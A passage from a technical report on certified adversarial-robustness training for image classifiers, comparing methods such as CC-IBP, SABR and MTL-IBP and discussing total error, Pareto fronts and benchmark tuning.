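| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 0.5 | 46.38% | 64.89% |
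| CC-IBP, 8/255 | 0.7 | 48.55% | 64.71% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.4 | 42.77% | 66.53% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.7 | 48.05% | 64.99% |

At the smaller radius, CC-IBP lowers verified error by 2.58 points and raises standard error by 1.98. At the larger radius, it lowers verified error by only 0.18 points and raises standard error by 2.17. The 0.18-point reduction may be noise, since verified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points when De Palma and colleagues repeated a CC-IBP run at that radius.

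De Palma and colleagues report a case on Tiny ImageNet where both errors fell together. The original SABR settings, with a box size of 0.4, gave a standard error of 71.15% and a verified error of 79.54% at ε = 1/255. When they reduced the box size to 0.01, the errors were 61.32% and 74.15%. They also strengthened a penalty on large weights, so the smaller box may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the original settings clearly did not give the best available trade-off between the two errors.

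In experiments by De Palma and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the α that brought the training loss closest to the worst-case loss often didn't produce the best network. They held back a fifth of the training images and estimated the worst-case loss on them by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong label. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and estimated worst-case loss. At ε = 2/255 the best networks came from losses that overestimated the worst case, and at ε = 8/255 from losses that underestimated it. A more accurate estimate of the worst case therefore doesn't by itself remove the trade-off.

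### What robustness costs and what provability adds

Standard error rises with the perturbation radius even in adversarial training, which does not aim to make robustness provable. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis and colleagues adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at several radii. Standard error was 19.3% at ε = 4/255 and 23.9% at ε = 8/255. They mainly studied how much further certified training raises standard error.

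They compared adversarial training with four certified methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet: IBP, FAST-IBP (a faster version of IBP), CROWN-IBP and COAP. COAP replaces each unstable ReLU with a fairly tight convex region. Their "robust error" comes from AutoAttack, so this report calls it attack error. The table shows adversarial training next to one of the stronger certified methods in each setting.

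| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FAST-IBP | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | FAST-IBP | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | Adversarial | 19.3% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | FAST-IBP | 44.9% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 23.9% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.9% | 67.3% |

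On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, certified training has higher standard error and higher attack error than adversarial training. Its attack error is lower on MNIST and slightly lower on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but its standard error is always higher. On Tiny ImageNet, De Bartolomeis and colleagues report that adversarial training has up to 35 points lower standard error and up to 20 points lower attack error.

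The gaps are often wider under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes instead of the largest single change. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, COAP had a standard error of 57.4% and an attack error of 63.0%, compared with about 17% and 38.6% for adversarial training. COAP was still the best certified method in that setting and on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, so the rule that looser bounds train better networks has exceptions.

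De Bartolomeis and colleagues identify three factors that widen the gap between COAP and adversarial training:

- **A larger radius.** On both CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, the gap in each error grew steadily with the radius.
- **Changes that point towards the other label.** They limited the attacker to a set of random directions and then added more, so that some came closer to the shortest path across the boundary between labels. On CIFAR-10 the gap reached 15 points in standard error and 5 in attack error.
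- **Labels that lie close together.** This is hard to vary in photographs, so they used points on two concentric spheres, one for each label. As the spheres moved closer together, the gap reached about 30 points in standard error and 35 in attack error.

All three also increased the number of unstable ReLUs during training. Convex relaxations are loosest for those units, so the increase fits the explanation based on loose bounds. It doesn't prove that explanation, because De Bartolomeis and colleagues could not change the number of unstable ReLUs while holding everything else fixed.

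Their comparison leaves out the mixed losses, which have since narrowed the gap. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, COAP misclassified roughly one clean image in three, against one in six for adversarial training. In Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH results at the same radius, MTL-IBP's standard error was about ten points higher than that of adversarial training, and its attack error was nearly five points higher. The two comparisons use different networks, so these figures give only a rough idea of the progress.

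### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the data themselves create a conflict between standard and verified error, which limits how much better training can help. The Bayes error is the lowest standard error any classifier could reach. It is above zero when some images are ambiguous, such as a blurred animal, seen from behind, that could be a cat or a dog.

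Robustness requires a classifier to give an image's label to every input within ε of it. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each label's probability evenly over the allowed changes, which blurs the boundary between labels. They prove that this blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. On two synthetic datasets with a radius of 0.15, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%, so verified error cannot fall below 32.51%.

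The best CTBENCH verified error given earlier, 35.59%, is consistent with this limit, since it is about three points higher. But the limit should also apply to robust error, whatever the training method, and the adversarially trained network in CTBENCH had an attack error of only 27.59% at the same radius. If the limit is right, strong attacks must have missed adversarial examples for almost 5% of the test images. That is possible, since nobody has verified that network, but it is far more than the 27 images in 10,000 that PGD missed on the small MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues.

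The calculation also depends on knowing how likely every possible image is under each label. Zhang and Sun estimate this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds the bumps up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and such estimates are very unreliable in that many dimensions. The bumps can also make two labels appear to overlap when their real images do not.

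Even with perfect estimates, their formula can set the limit too low because it allows for the attack twice. Suppose every image of one label sits at 0 on a line, every image of the other sits at 2.5, and an attacker can move an image by 1. A classifier that switches labels at 1.25 is right on every image under every allowed change, so robust error can be 0%. The formula first spreads the labels over the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. It then counts a spread-out point as an error if the other label's interval lies within a further distance of 1. The points between 0.5 and 1 and between 1.5 and 2 meet this condition, and they make up a quarter of the total. The formula therefore gives a minimum error of 25%, although the true minimum is 0%.

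A classifier's robust error can't be lower than its standard error, and its standard error can't be lower than the Bayes error, which is the error that remains because some images are ambiguous. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error at no more than 5.2% for CIFAR-10, so ambiguous images alone explain only a small part of today's verified error.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue, by contrast, that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory if images with different labels lie far enough apart, an assumption they consider mild and realistic. For example, suppose there are two labels, A and B, whose images are always more than 2ε apart. Let the margin for A be the distance to the nearest possible image of B minus the distance to the nearest possible image of A. On an image of A, the second distance is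 zero and the first is more than 2ε, so the margin is more than 2ε. A change of at most ε to the image moves each distance by at most ε, so the margin stays positive. The classifier is therefore always right, and checking that the margin exceeds 2ε is enough to prove it robust.

Zhang and Sun reply that real images are not perfectly separated, because photography and compression lose information. They cite a study in which human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement is evidence against perfect separation, but their low estimate of the Bayes error suggests that most of it is mild.

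The greater weakness in Mangal and colleagues' argument is that the ideal classifier needs every possible image of each label. A developer has only a finite training set, and the training image closest to a new photograph in pixel distance is a poor guide to what the photograph shows. Their argument shows that an accurate and certifiable classifier can exist, but not that anyone can train one from 50,000 images.

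They suggest getting closer by training with a certifier based on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the scores can change when the input changes by a given amount. Results that De Palma and colleagues collected give this some support. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet, a network whose architecture builds in such a limit, did better than their MTL-IBP network on both standard error (45.16% against 46.65%) and verified error (59.61% against 64.56%). At ε = 2/255, SortNet did worse on both standard error (32.28% against 19.89%) and verified error (43.06% against 36.76%). Neither approach has reached the lowest errors the data allow at both radii, and much of today's trade-off comes from the available networks and training methods.

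### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation to try to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained adversarially, while the student also trains on IBP bounds so that a verifier can certify it.

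In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter its last layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, it starts at the student's value on the attacked image and finds two points, each a fraction α of the way to one end of the IBP interval. The penalty is the squared distance between the teacher's value and whichever point is further from it. For example, if the teacher's value is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.5, the IBP interval runs from −1 to 4 and α = 0.1, then the two points are 1.25 and 1.75, and the penalty is (2 − 1.25)² ≈ 0.56. The student can reduce the penalty by moving its features closer to the teacher's or by narrowing the interval.

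De Palma reports that CC-Dist significantly improves the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, and that the student networks have far better certified robustness than their teachers. He also finds that the teacher's resistance to attacks is essential. But he describes the loss of standard accuracy in certified networks as significant, so distillation has not closed the gap to adversarial training.

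Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, trains the student to imitate the teacher's label probabilities instead. Its loss is the MTL-IBP mixture, except that the attack term compares the student's probabilities on the attacked image with the teacher's on the unmodified one. They prove that this is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as the labels. If the teacher gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, the attack term is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities under attack. Ordinary adversarial training would keep pushing the student towards 100% cat.

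Melis and colleagues found that, under the same conditions, imitating probabilities gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than imitating features. That figure reflects only verified error, so a developer would still need to compare the two methods' standard errors before concluding that the trade-off had improved.

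## Adding the two errors into a total error

It is hard to rank a network with a low verified error against one with a low standard error. Adding the two errors gives a single number to rank by, the total error:

total error = standard error + verified error

The total error ranges from 0%, when the classifier is right on every test image and the verifier proves all of them safe, to 200%, when the classifier is wrong on every image. The invented classifier from the first section, with a standard error of 20% and a verified error of 45%, has a total error of 65%. Some researchers add the two accuracies instead, which gives 200% minus the total error, or 135% here.

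Researchers who add standard and verified error rarely name the sum, and a search for "total error" may turn up no paper on certified training that uses the term this way. The sum is also seldom a paper's main result. Melis and colleagues call certified accuracy the primary metric in the certified training literature, and Mao and colleagues call it the main one. Zhang and colleagues list standard and verified error in separate rows. The sum is more useful earlier, when researchers choose which of their many trained networks to report.

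### Why researchers add the errors

Certified training has many settings, and a developer who tunes them soon has dozens of networks to rank. Ranking by verified error alone favours any reduction in it, however much standard error rises. Ranking by total error penalises a network if a small gain in one error comes with a larger loss in the other. For example, when De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP networks at ε = 8/255, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered verified error by only 0.18 points but raised standard error by 2.17 points, so total error rose from 111.27% to 113.26%.

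The retuned MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues is a milder case. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy only. Compared with the original MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, verified error fell by 1.17 percentage points and standard error rose by 1.29. Total error rose from 56.65% to 56.77%, so the retuning brought no improvement by this measure.

Ranking by the sum also never places a network above another that has both a lower standard error and a lower verified error. The developer doesn't have to choose weights explicitly, though adding the errors implicitly weights them equally.

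It is unclear how many researchers tune this way. Kaulen and colleagues write that De Palma and colleagues optimised for a sum of clean and certified accuracy, and that most other papers don't disclose what they optimised for. But the appendix by De Palma and colleagues describes a manual search, first for the order of magnitude of α and then for its digits, and doesn't mention a sum of accuracies. They used a sum of losses in a separate experiment. The standard tuning routine in CTRAIN, the software library that Kaulen and colleagues used, returns a Pareto front over the two accuracies instead of a single best network.

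### Sums of losses

A sum of losses can rank networks differently from a sum of errors. Each image adds either 0 or 1 to an error count, but its loss depends on how far the margin is from zero and has no upper limit.

Suppose two networks classify the same ten images correctly, each with a margin of 4. For network A, the verifier's lower bound on the margin is 2 on nine images and −10 on the tenth. For network B, it is 2 on seven images and −0.1 on the other three. With the two-label loss from the previous section, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the results are:

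| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average verified loss | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Sum of losses | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Standard error | 0% | 0% |
| Verified error | 10% | 30% |
| Total error | 10% | 30% |

Network B has the lower sum of losses because its three failures are narrow and network A's single failure is very large, but network A has the lower total error because it fails on fewer images.

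A loss does have an advantage on a small sample, because two similar networks could easily have the same number of verified errors but would still have different losses. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss on only 100 validation images because branch and bound is so slow, and on 100 images a verified error of 36% has a standard deviation of almost 5 points. The values of α they chose by the sum of losses gave test results close to the best then known for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, so the sum worked well as a tuning rule.

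Other papers add losses during training. Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, used the plain sum of the attack loss and the IBP loss as a baseline. Their method, AdvIBP, adjusts the weights of the two losses as training proceeds, and reduced verified error by 9.1% to 31.9% compared with that baseline. They argue that a weighted sum of losses makes sense only if the two goals don't compete, which is rarely the case.

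Later results weaken that argument. MTL-IBP also uses a weighted sum of the two losses, with a fixed weight, and De Palma and colleagues obtained lower standard and verified errors with it than AdvIBP had reached. The rest of the training procedure also mattered a great deal. With equal weights at ε = 8/255, Fan and Li's version gave an IBP verified error of 73.78%, while De Palma and colleagues reached 65.39% with a newer initialisation and regularisation. We therefore can't judge equal weights for ranking finished networks by how well they work in a training loss.

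### What the sum measures

Every misclassified image counts towards both standard and verified error, so it enters the sum twice. An image that the classifier labels correctly but the verifier can't prove safe enters once:

total error = 2 × standard error + (verified error − standard error)

The invented classifier gets 200 of its 1,000 images wrong and has no proof for another 250. The wrong images count twice, adding 400, and the others count once, adding 250. The total error is therefore 650 per 1,000 images, or 65%.

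Verified error counts an image once, whether the classifier gets the unmodified image wrong or gets it right without a proof of robustness. Adding standard error counts only the misclassified images a second time. Correcting a misclassified image without proving it robust therefore lowers total error by as much as proving robustness for an image that was already classified correctly.

Total error also gives standard and verified error equal weights. Half the total is the average of the two errors, which is 32.5% for the invented classifier. This average is an upper limit on the error rate if an adversary attacks a randomly chosen half of all inputs. A developer who expects attacks on a different share of inputs needs unequal weights.

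Research on adversarial training uses a similar measure called *weighted robust accuracy*, a weighted average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) sets both weights to 0.5. The measure uses attack error where total error uses verified error, so it provides no guarantee. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) uses this average to pick the best checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. In one of its comparisons on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the proposed AW-Net has 73.98% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under a PGD attack. A ResNet-50, a standard architecture, has 69.59% and 45.13%. AW-Net has the higher average, 58.32% against 57.36%, although the ResNet-50 classifies more images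 correctly under attack.

A wide range of pairs of standard and verified error can also add up to the same total. Standard error can't exceed verified error, so it is at most half the total, and verified error is at least half. Verified error can't exceed 100%, so when the total is above 100%, standard error must be at least the total minus 100%. A total of 120% could therefore come from two errors of 60%, or from a standard error of 20% and a verified error of 100%.

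### Natural error, boundary error and missing proofs

TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019, is based on a similar decomposition. It splits robust error into natural error (another name for standard error) and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to cause a mistake.

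Robust error can be split into standard error and boundary error because it includes every standard error, as it does under the definitions in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025). Subtracting standard error from robust error leaves the boundary error.

Verified error has a third part, the images that are robust but that the verifier fails to prove:

- robust error = natural error + boundary error
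- verified error = natural error + boundary error + unproved but robust
- total error = 2 × natural error + boundary error + unproved but robust

We can calculate all three parts of total error for the small MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified completely. Natural error was 1.89%, boundary error was 2.49%, and another 1.44% of images were robust but the best earlier verifier couldn't prove it. Natural error counts twice in the total because it is part of both standard and verified error. Total error was therefore 3.78 + 2.49 + 1.44 = 7.71% with the earlier verifier and 6.27% with the complete one, so almost a fifth of the 7.71% came from the earlier verifier's weakness.

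TRADES trains on a loss for natural error plus a penalty for boundary error, with a weight that the developer sets. Total error fixes the corresponding ratio of natural to boundary error at two to one. It also gives the same weight to an image that an attacker can cause the classifier to mislabel and a safe image on which the verifier reached its time limit.

For most networks nobody knows the exact boundary error, but an attack narrows it down. Fan and Li report standard, PGD and verified errors for AdvIBP and for CROWN-IBP on the same CIFAR-10 architecture at ε = 8/255:

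| | AdvIBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 52.86% | 54.02% |
| Correct, but broken by PGD | 8.80% | 11.40% |
| Correct, not broken, not proved | 4.91% | 1.52% |
| Verified error | 66.57% | 66.94% |
| Total error | 119.43% | 120.96% |

The totals differ by only 1.53 points. If all the images in the third row turned out to be robust, AdvIBP's total would fall to 114.52% and CROWN-IBP's to 119.44%, a difference of almost 5 points. Reporting the attack error alongside the total shows how much a better verifier might lower the total.

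### Published totals on CIFAR-10

The table below adds up results that De Palma and colleagues collected in 2023. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Total, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 | Total, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 21.60 | 39.50 | 61.10 | 48.30 | 72.50 | 120.80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.48 | 46.03 | 74.51 | 53.71 | 66.62 | 120.33 |
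| AdvIBP | 40.61 | 51.66 | 92.27 | 52.86 | 66.57 | 119.43 |
| SortNet | 32.28 | 43.06 | 75.34 | 45.16 | 59.61 | 104.77 |
| SABR | 20.11 | 36.72 | 56.83 | 47.62 | 64.87 | 112.49 |
| CC-IBP | 19.91 | 36.22 | 56.13 | 46.29 | 64.73 | 111.02 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from different architectures and verifiers, and De Palma and colleagues tuned on the test images, as was customary. Kaulen and colleagues have since found SABR settings at ε = 2/255 that improve both clean and certified accuracy by more than a point over earlier results, which would lower total error by more than two points. They also cut CROWN-IBP's standard error at that radius by nearly six points from the best published result.

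CC-IBP has the lowest standard error and the lowest verified error at radius 2/255, and SortNet has the lowest of both at 8/255, so the sum isn't needed to find the best network at either radius. Total error affects the ranking of two networks only when one has lower standard error and the other has lower verified error, which is also when reporting only the sum loses the most information.

COLT and CROWN-IBP at ε = 8/255 are such a pair. COLT is a form of adversarial training that attacks the network's intermediate values, within regions that contain every value an allowed change to the image could produce. CROWN-IBP trains on bounds computed by a verifier. Their total errors differ by 0.47 points, but of the 10,000 test images, COLT labels 541 more correctly and CROWN-IBP has robustness proofs for 588 more. The proofs cover 53% of the images COLT labels correctly and 72% of those CROWN-IBP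 labels correctly.

Even the order of COLT and CROWN-IBP is uncertain, because it depends on the version of CROWN-IBP. The figures in the table come from a later version. For the earlier one, Fan and Li list a standard error of 54.02% and a verified error of 66.94%. This gives a total error of 120.96%, which puts COLT slightly ahead.

Chance could also account for the gap. Each image contributes 0, 1 or 2 to the total, so for a standard error of s and a verified error of v, written as fractions, the standard deviation of the total on N images is

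√((3s + v − (s + v)²) / N)

On 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the total error is about 0.85 points for COLT and 0.91 for CROWN-IBP. If each were tested on a separate set of that size, the difference between their total errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, more than twice the observed difference of 0.47. Testing both on the same images would usually reduce that standard deviation, by an amount that depends on how often they fail on the same ones.

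Total error therefore barely helps a developer choose between COLT and CROWN-IBP. COLT's lower standard error matters more if the classifier will rarely face an attack, while CROWN-IBP is the better choice if someone must be able to rely on the proofs, because it proves robustness for more inputs.

### When a network without proofs has the lower total

Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a standard error of 5% and no robustness proofs, so its verified error is 100% and its total error is 105%. At ε = 8/255, CC-IBP has a total error of 111.02%, so a developer choosing between the two by total error would pick the ordinary network, which has no guarantee on any image. Only SortNet, at 104.77%, has a lower total than the ordinary network, and the difference is just 0.23 percentage points.

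At this radius, CC-IBP has a higher total error than the ordinary network because its standard error is 41.29 points higher and it certifies only 35.27% of the images. A certified network has the lower total only if its certified accuracy is greater than the rise in standard error. CC-IBP easily meets this condition at ε = 2/255, where its standard error is 14.91 points higher and its certified accuracy is 63.78%.

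Published networks show the same problem. The adversarially trained network of Gowal and colleagues at ε = 8/255 has a standard error of 20.33% and the trivial verified error of 100%. These add up to 120.33%, the same total as CROWN-IBP in the table above, even though CROWN-IBP has proofs for a third of the test images and the adversarially trained network has none.

The problem can also arise at a small radius if the dataset is difficult. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, De Palma and colleagues report a standard error of 77.27% and a verified error of 86.70% for Exp-IBP at ε = 1/255, a total of 163.97%. A network without any proofs has a verified error of 100%, so it would have a lower total if its standard error were below 63.97%.

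Equal weights cause fewer problems in adversarial training, where robustness comes with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* lists an undefended network with 93.35% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD, which average to 46.68%. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison has 83.87% and 46.84%, which average to 65.36%. Its average is much higher because its clean accuracy is only 9.48 points lower. The same formula fails in certified training at 8/255 because much more clean accuracy is lost for each point of robustness gained.

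Weighting the two errors unequally can correct the ranking in a particular case. If verified error counted 1.2 times as much as standard error, CC-IBP would have a lower total error than the ordinary network at 8/255. But a network without proofs could still have a lower total than a certified network with a higher standard error, so a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on weights alone.

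### Setting a limit on each error

The more reliable remedy is to set a maximum for each error and to compare totals only among the networks that meet both. Kaulen and colleagues set such limits in their search for good settings, although they don't rank by the sum. They wanted to avoid spending computing time on networks with high accuracy on one measure and very low accuracy on the other, such as those that SABR and MTL-IBP produce when their settings reduce them to adversarial training. Turned from accuracies into errors, their limits are:

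| Dataset and radius | Highest standard error | Highest verified error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 40% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 60% | 75% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 80% | 85% |

At ε = 8/255, the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one exceed the limit on verified error, while CC-IBP meets both limits. A classifier that always gives the same answer also fails, because its standard error on CIFAR-10 is 90%.

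COLT and CROWN-IBP both meet these limits, and their total errors remain nearly equal. The limits are deliberately loose, to keep a search away from useless settings. A developer with a specific application can often set stricter ones. For example, only CROWN-IBP has a verified error below 70%, and only COLT has a standard error below 50%, so neither network is good enough for an application that requires both, however low its total error.

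The developer should set the limits before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to move a limit until a favoured network passes. For verified error, the developer also has to specify the verifier and its time limit. Results very close to a limit need caution. If the limit on verified error is 75%, the standard deviation near that limit is about 0.4 points on 10,000 images, so networks measured at 74.8% and 75.2% may be equally good, although only the first passes.

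## Comparing methods along the whole trade-off

A developer can use limits on both errors to choose among finished networks. Comparing training methods is harder because each method can produce many networks, but papers usually report only one pair of errors per method at each radius. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this misleads readers, since results from a single setting don't show the range of trade-offs a method can reach.

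Suppose the published standard and verified errors are 20% and 45% for method X, and 30% and 35% for method Y. Y may be better at lowering verified error, or its developers may just have put more weight on the verified loss. If X could reach 28% and 33% at a higher weight, it would beat Y on both errors, but nobody could tell this from the published pairs.

### Building and reading a Pareto front

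One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both standard and verified error and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front of a set of networks contains those that no other network in the set dominates. One can find it by sorting the networks by standard error, lowest first, and keeping each network whose verified error is lower than that of every network before it.

Kaulen and colleagues list three networks from each method's front, one from each end and one from the middle. The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to their twelve CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, with accuracies converted to errors.

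| Training | Standard error | Verified error | On the combined front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 37.80% | 71.67% | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 38.57% | 71.28% | yes |
| SABR | 40.88% | 71.32% | no, CROWN-IBP (38.57%) dominates it |
| MTL-IBP | 41.18% | 67.45% | yes |
| SABR | 41.88% | 68.45% | no, MTL-IBP (41.18%) dominates it |
| IBP | 43.13% | 67.17% | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 44.89% | 66.23% | yes |
| MTL-IBP | 44.97% | 65.28% | yes |
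| SABR | 45.07% | 65.04% | yes |
| MTL-IBP | 48.13% | 64.26% | yes |
| IBP | 49.02% | 64.65% | no, MTL-IBP (48.13%) dominates it |
| CROWN-IBP | 50.27% | 65.22% | no, MTL-IBP (48.13%) dominates it |

Eight networks remain, with at least one from each of the four methods. Comparing neighbours on the front shows how much standard error rises as verified error falls. Moving from the first CROWN-IBP network to the first MTL-IBP network raises standard error by 2.61 points and lowers verified error by 3.83 points. Moving from the last SABR network to the last MTL-IBP network raises standard error by 3.06 points and lowers verified error by only 0.78 points.

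A network on the front can still be a poor choice. On Tiny ImageNet, one SABR network on the front has a standard error of 57.73% and a verified error of 76.87%, while another has 57.90% and 72.58%. Most developers would probably accept 0.17 points more standard error to reduce verified error by 4.29 points. The front also depends on which networks people have trained, so a new network can push old ones off it.

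If every network on method A's front is dominated by some network on method B's, then B is better at that radius, at least within the range tested. If the fronts cross, the better method depends on which trade-off the developer needs.

### What a weighted sum misses

Networks A, B and C have standard errors of 20%, 26% and 30% and verified errors of 45%, 41% and 35%. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. However, a weighted sum with weight w on standard error and 1 − w on verified error never ranks B first. B's standard error is 6 points higher than A's and its verified error is 4 points lower, so B beats A only if w is below 0.4. B beats C only if w is above 0.6, and no value of w meets both conditions. The total errors, which weight the two errors equally, are 65% for A, 67% for B and 65% for C.

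On a plot of verified error against standard error, the straight line from A to C is at 39% verified error when standard error is 26%, the same as B's. B lies above this line, so minimizing a weighted sum of the two errors never selects it, whatever the weights. But if an application allows a standard error of at most 28% and a verified error of at most 42%, B is the only one of the three networks that qualifies.

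A developer could try to get around this by running A on a random 40% of inputs and C on the rest, which gives an average standard error of 26% and an average verified error of 39%. That matches B's standard error and beats its verified error by 2 points. But an adversary who can submit the same image repeatedly may do so until the weaker network answers. An image then counts as verified only if both networks are proved robust on it, which is true of at most 55% of images, so the verified error is at least 45%.

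Dents are common in practice. Of the eight networks on the front in the table above, only four have the lowest weighted sum of errors for at least one choice of weights. Neither CROWN-IBP network is among those four.

### One codebase for every method

A fair comparison along the trade-off requires measuring each network fairly. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH (released in 2024, revised in 2025) because papers had been comparing new methods with quoted figures for older ones, even though the training schedules, verifiers and tuning effort differed. They put six certified methods and two adversarial ones into one codebase, used the same architecture for all of them, and verified the networks from the certified methods with the same complete verifier and time limit.

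Rewriting the code exposed faults that readers of the papers could hardly have noticed. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using statistics from the current batch of images. In some implementations these statistics changed more than once in a single training step, so different parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues set the statistics once per batch. They also found that published settings often led to overfitting, and searched for a stronger penalty on large weights.

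They then tuned every method over a grid of settings for the highest certified accuracy, treating any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus. The next table compares IBP with the best of the newer methods by verified error, before and after this work.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, published | Best newer, published | Gap | IBP, CTBENCH | Best newer, CTBENCH | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.90% | 6.38% | 0.52 | 6.20% | 6.05% | 0.15 |
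| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.15% | 36.76% | 10.39 | 44.01% | 35.59% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.03% | 64.56% | 0.47 | 64.72% | 64.59% | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 82.13% | 73.91% | 8.22 | 80.18% | 72.27% | 7.91 |

At the two larger radii, about 70% of the claimed advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage on MNIST is within the noise. Over three random seeds, verified error averaged 6.18% for IBP and 6.10% for TAPS, the best newer method there, with standard deviations of about 0.1 percentage points. At the two smaller radii, most of the advantage remained.

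The choice of seed also matters when reading older papers. Mao and colleagues say that published results are usually the best of three runs, whereas they used the same fixed seed throughout. A fixed seed can still give a better result than the average. The MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255 has a verified error of 35.59%, but the average over three seeds was 36.00%. Using the average removes about a third of the network's improvement over the original result.

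CTBENCH still gives one pair of errors per method. At ε = 8/255, IBP nearly caught up with MTL-IBP on verified error, while its disadvantage in standard error grew from 4.41 to 5.77 points. Since the tuning aimed only at certified accuracy, we can't tell from these figures whether IBP could have achieved a lower standard error with little increase in verified error.

### Searching for whole fronts

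Kaulen and colleagues set out to answer that kind of question by searching for each method's entire front. Their main experiments cover IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at both radii and on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255. Further experiments add MNIST, other architectures, and the methods CC-IBP and Exp-IBP.

The search uses the hypervolume to measure how much a new network improves a front. When networks are plotted by standard and certified accuracy, each one covers the rectangle of all pairs that are no better than its own on either measure. The hypervolume is the area that the whole front covers. Networks A, B and C from the earlier example have accuracies of (0.80, 0.55), (0.74, 0.59) and (0.70, 0.65). Together they cover an area of 0.5116, and without B they would cover 0.5100. B therefore increases the hypervolume slightly, even though A or C would always have a higher weighted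 sum of the two accuracies.

For each method and benchmark, the search runs as follows:

1. Set wide ranges for 12 to 14 settings, such as the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the radius used in training and the weight on the verified loss. Known good settings get no preference.
2. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings. Measure their standard accuracy and the accuracy that fast verifiers can certify.
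3. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to each of the two accuracies. It predicts how an untried combination would perform and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. Train the combination with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, add the result to the data, and refit. Stop after 100 trials.
5. Run the search with three random seeds and pool the fronts. If more than five networks remain, group those with nearly the same accuracies and keep one from each group. Verify the survivors with a complete verifier.

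The search aims only for networks within the limits on both errors given in the previous section. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, these are a standard error of 40% and a verified error of 60%. The search checks verified error with fast verifiers, which could exclude good networks. For example, the CTBENCH network trained with MTL-IBP at this radius has a verified error of 76.69% with CROWN-IBP bounds but 35.59% with a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues also run CROWN, which can prove more than CROWN-IBP, but it would have to certify many more of this network's images to bring it within the limit.

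### Which method leads where

The next table gives the lowest standard error and the lowest verified error on each method's front. The two figures in a cell come from different networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 24.74% / 44.01% | 37.80% / 64.65% | 65.76% / 78.18% |
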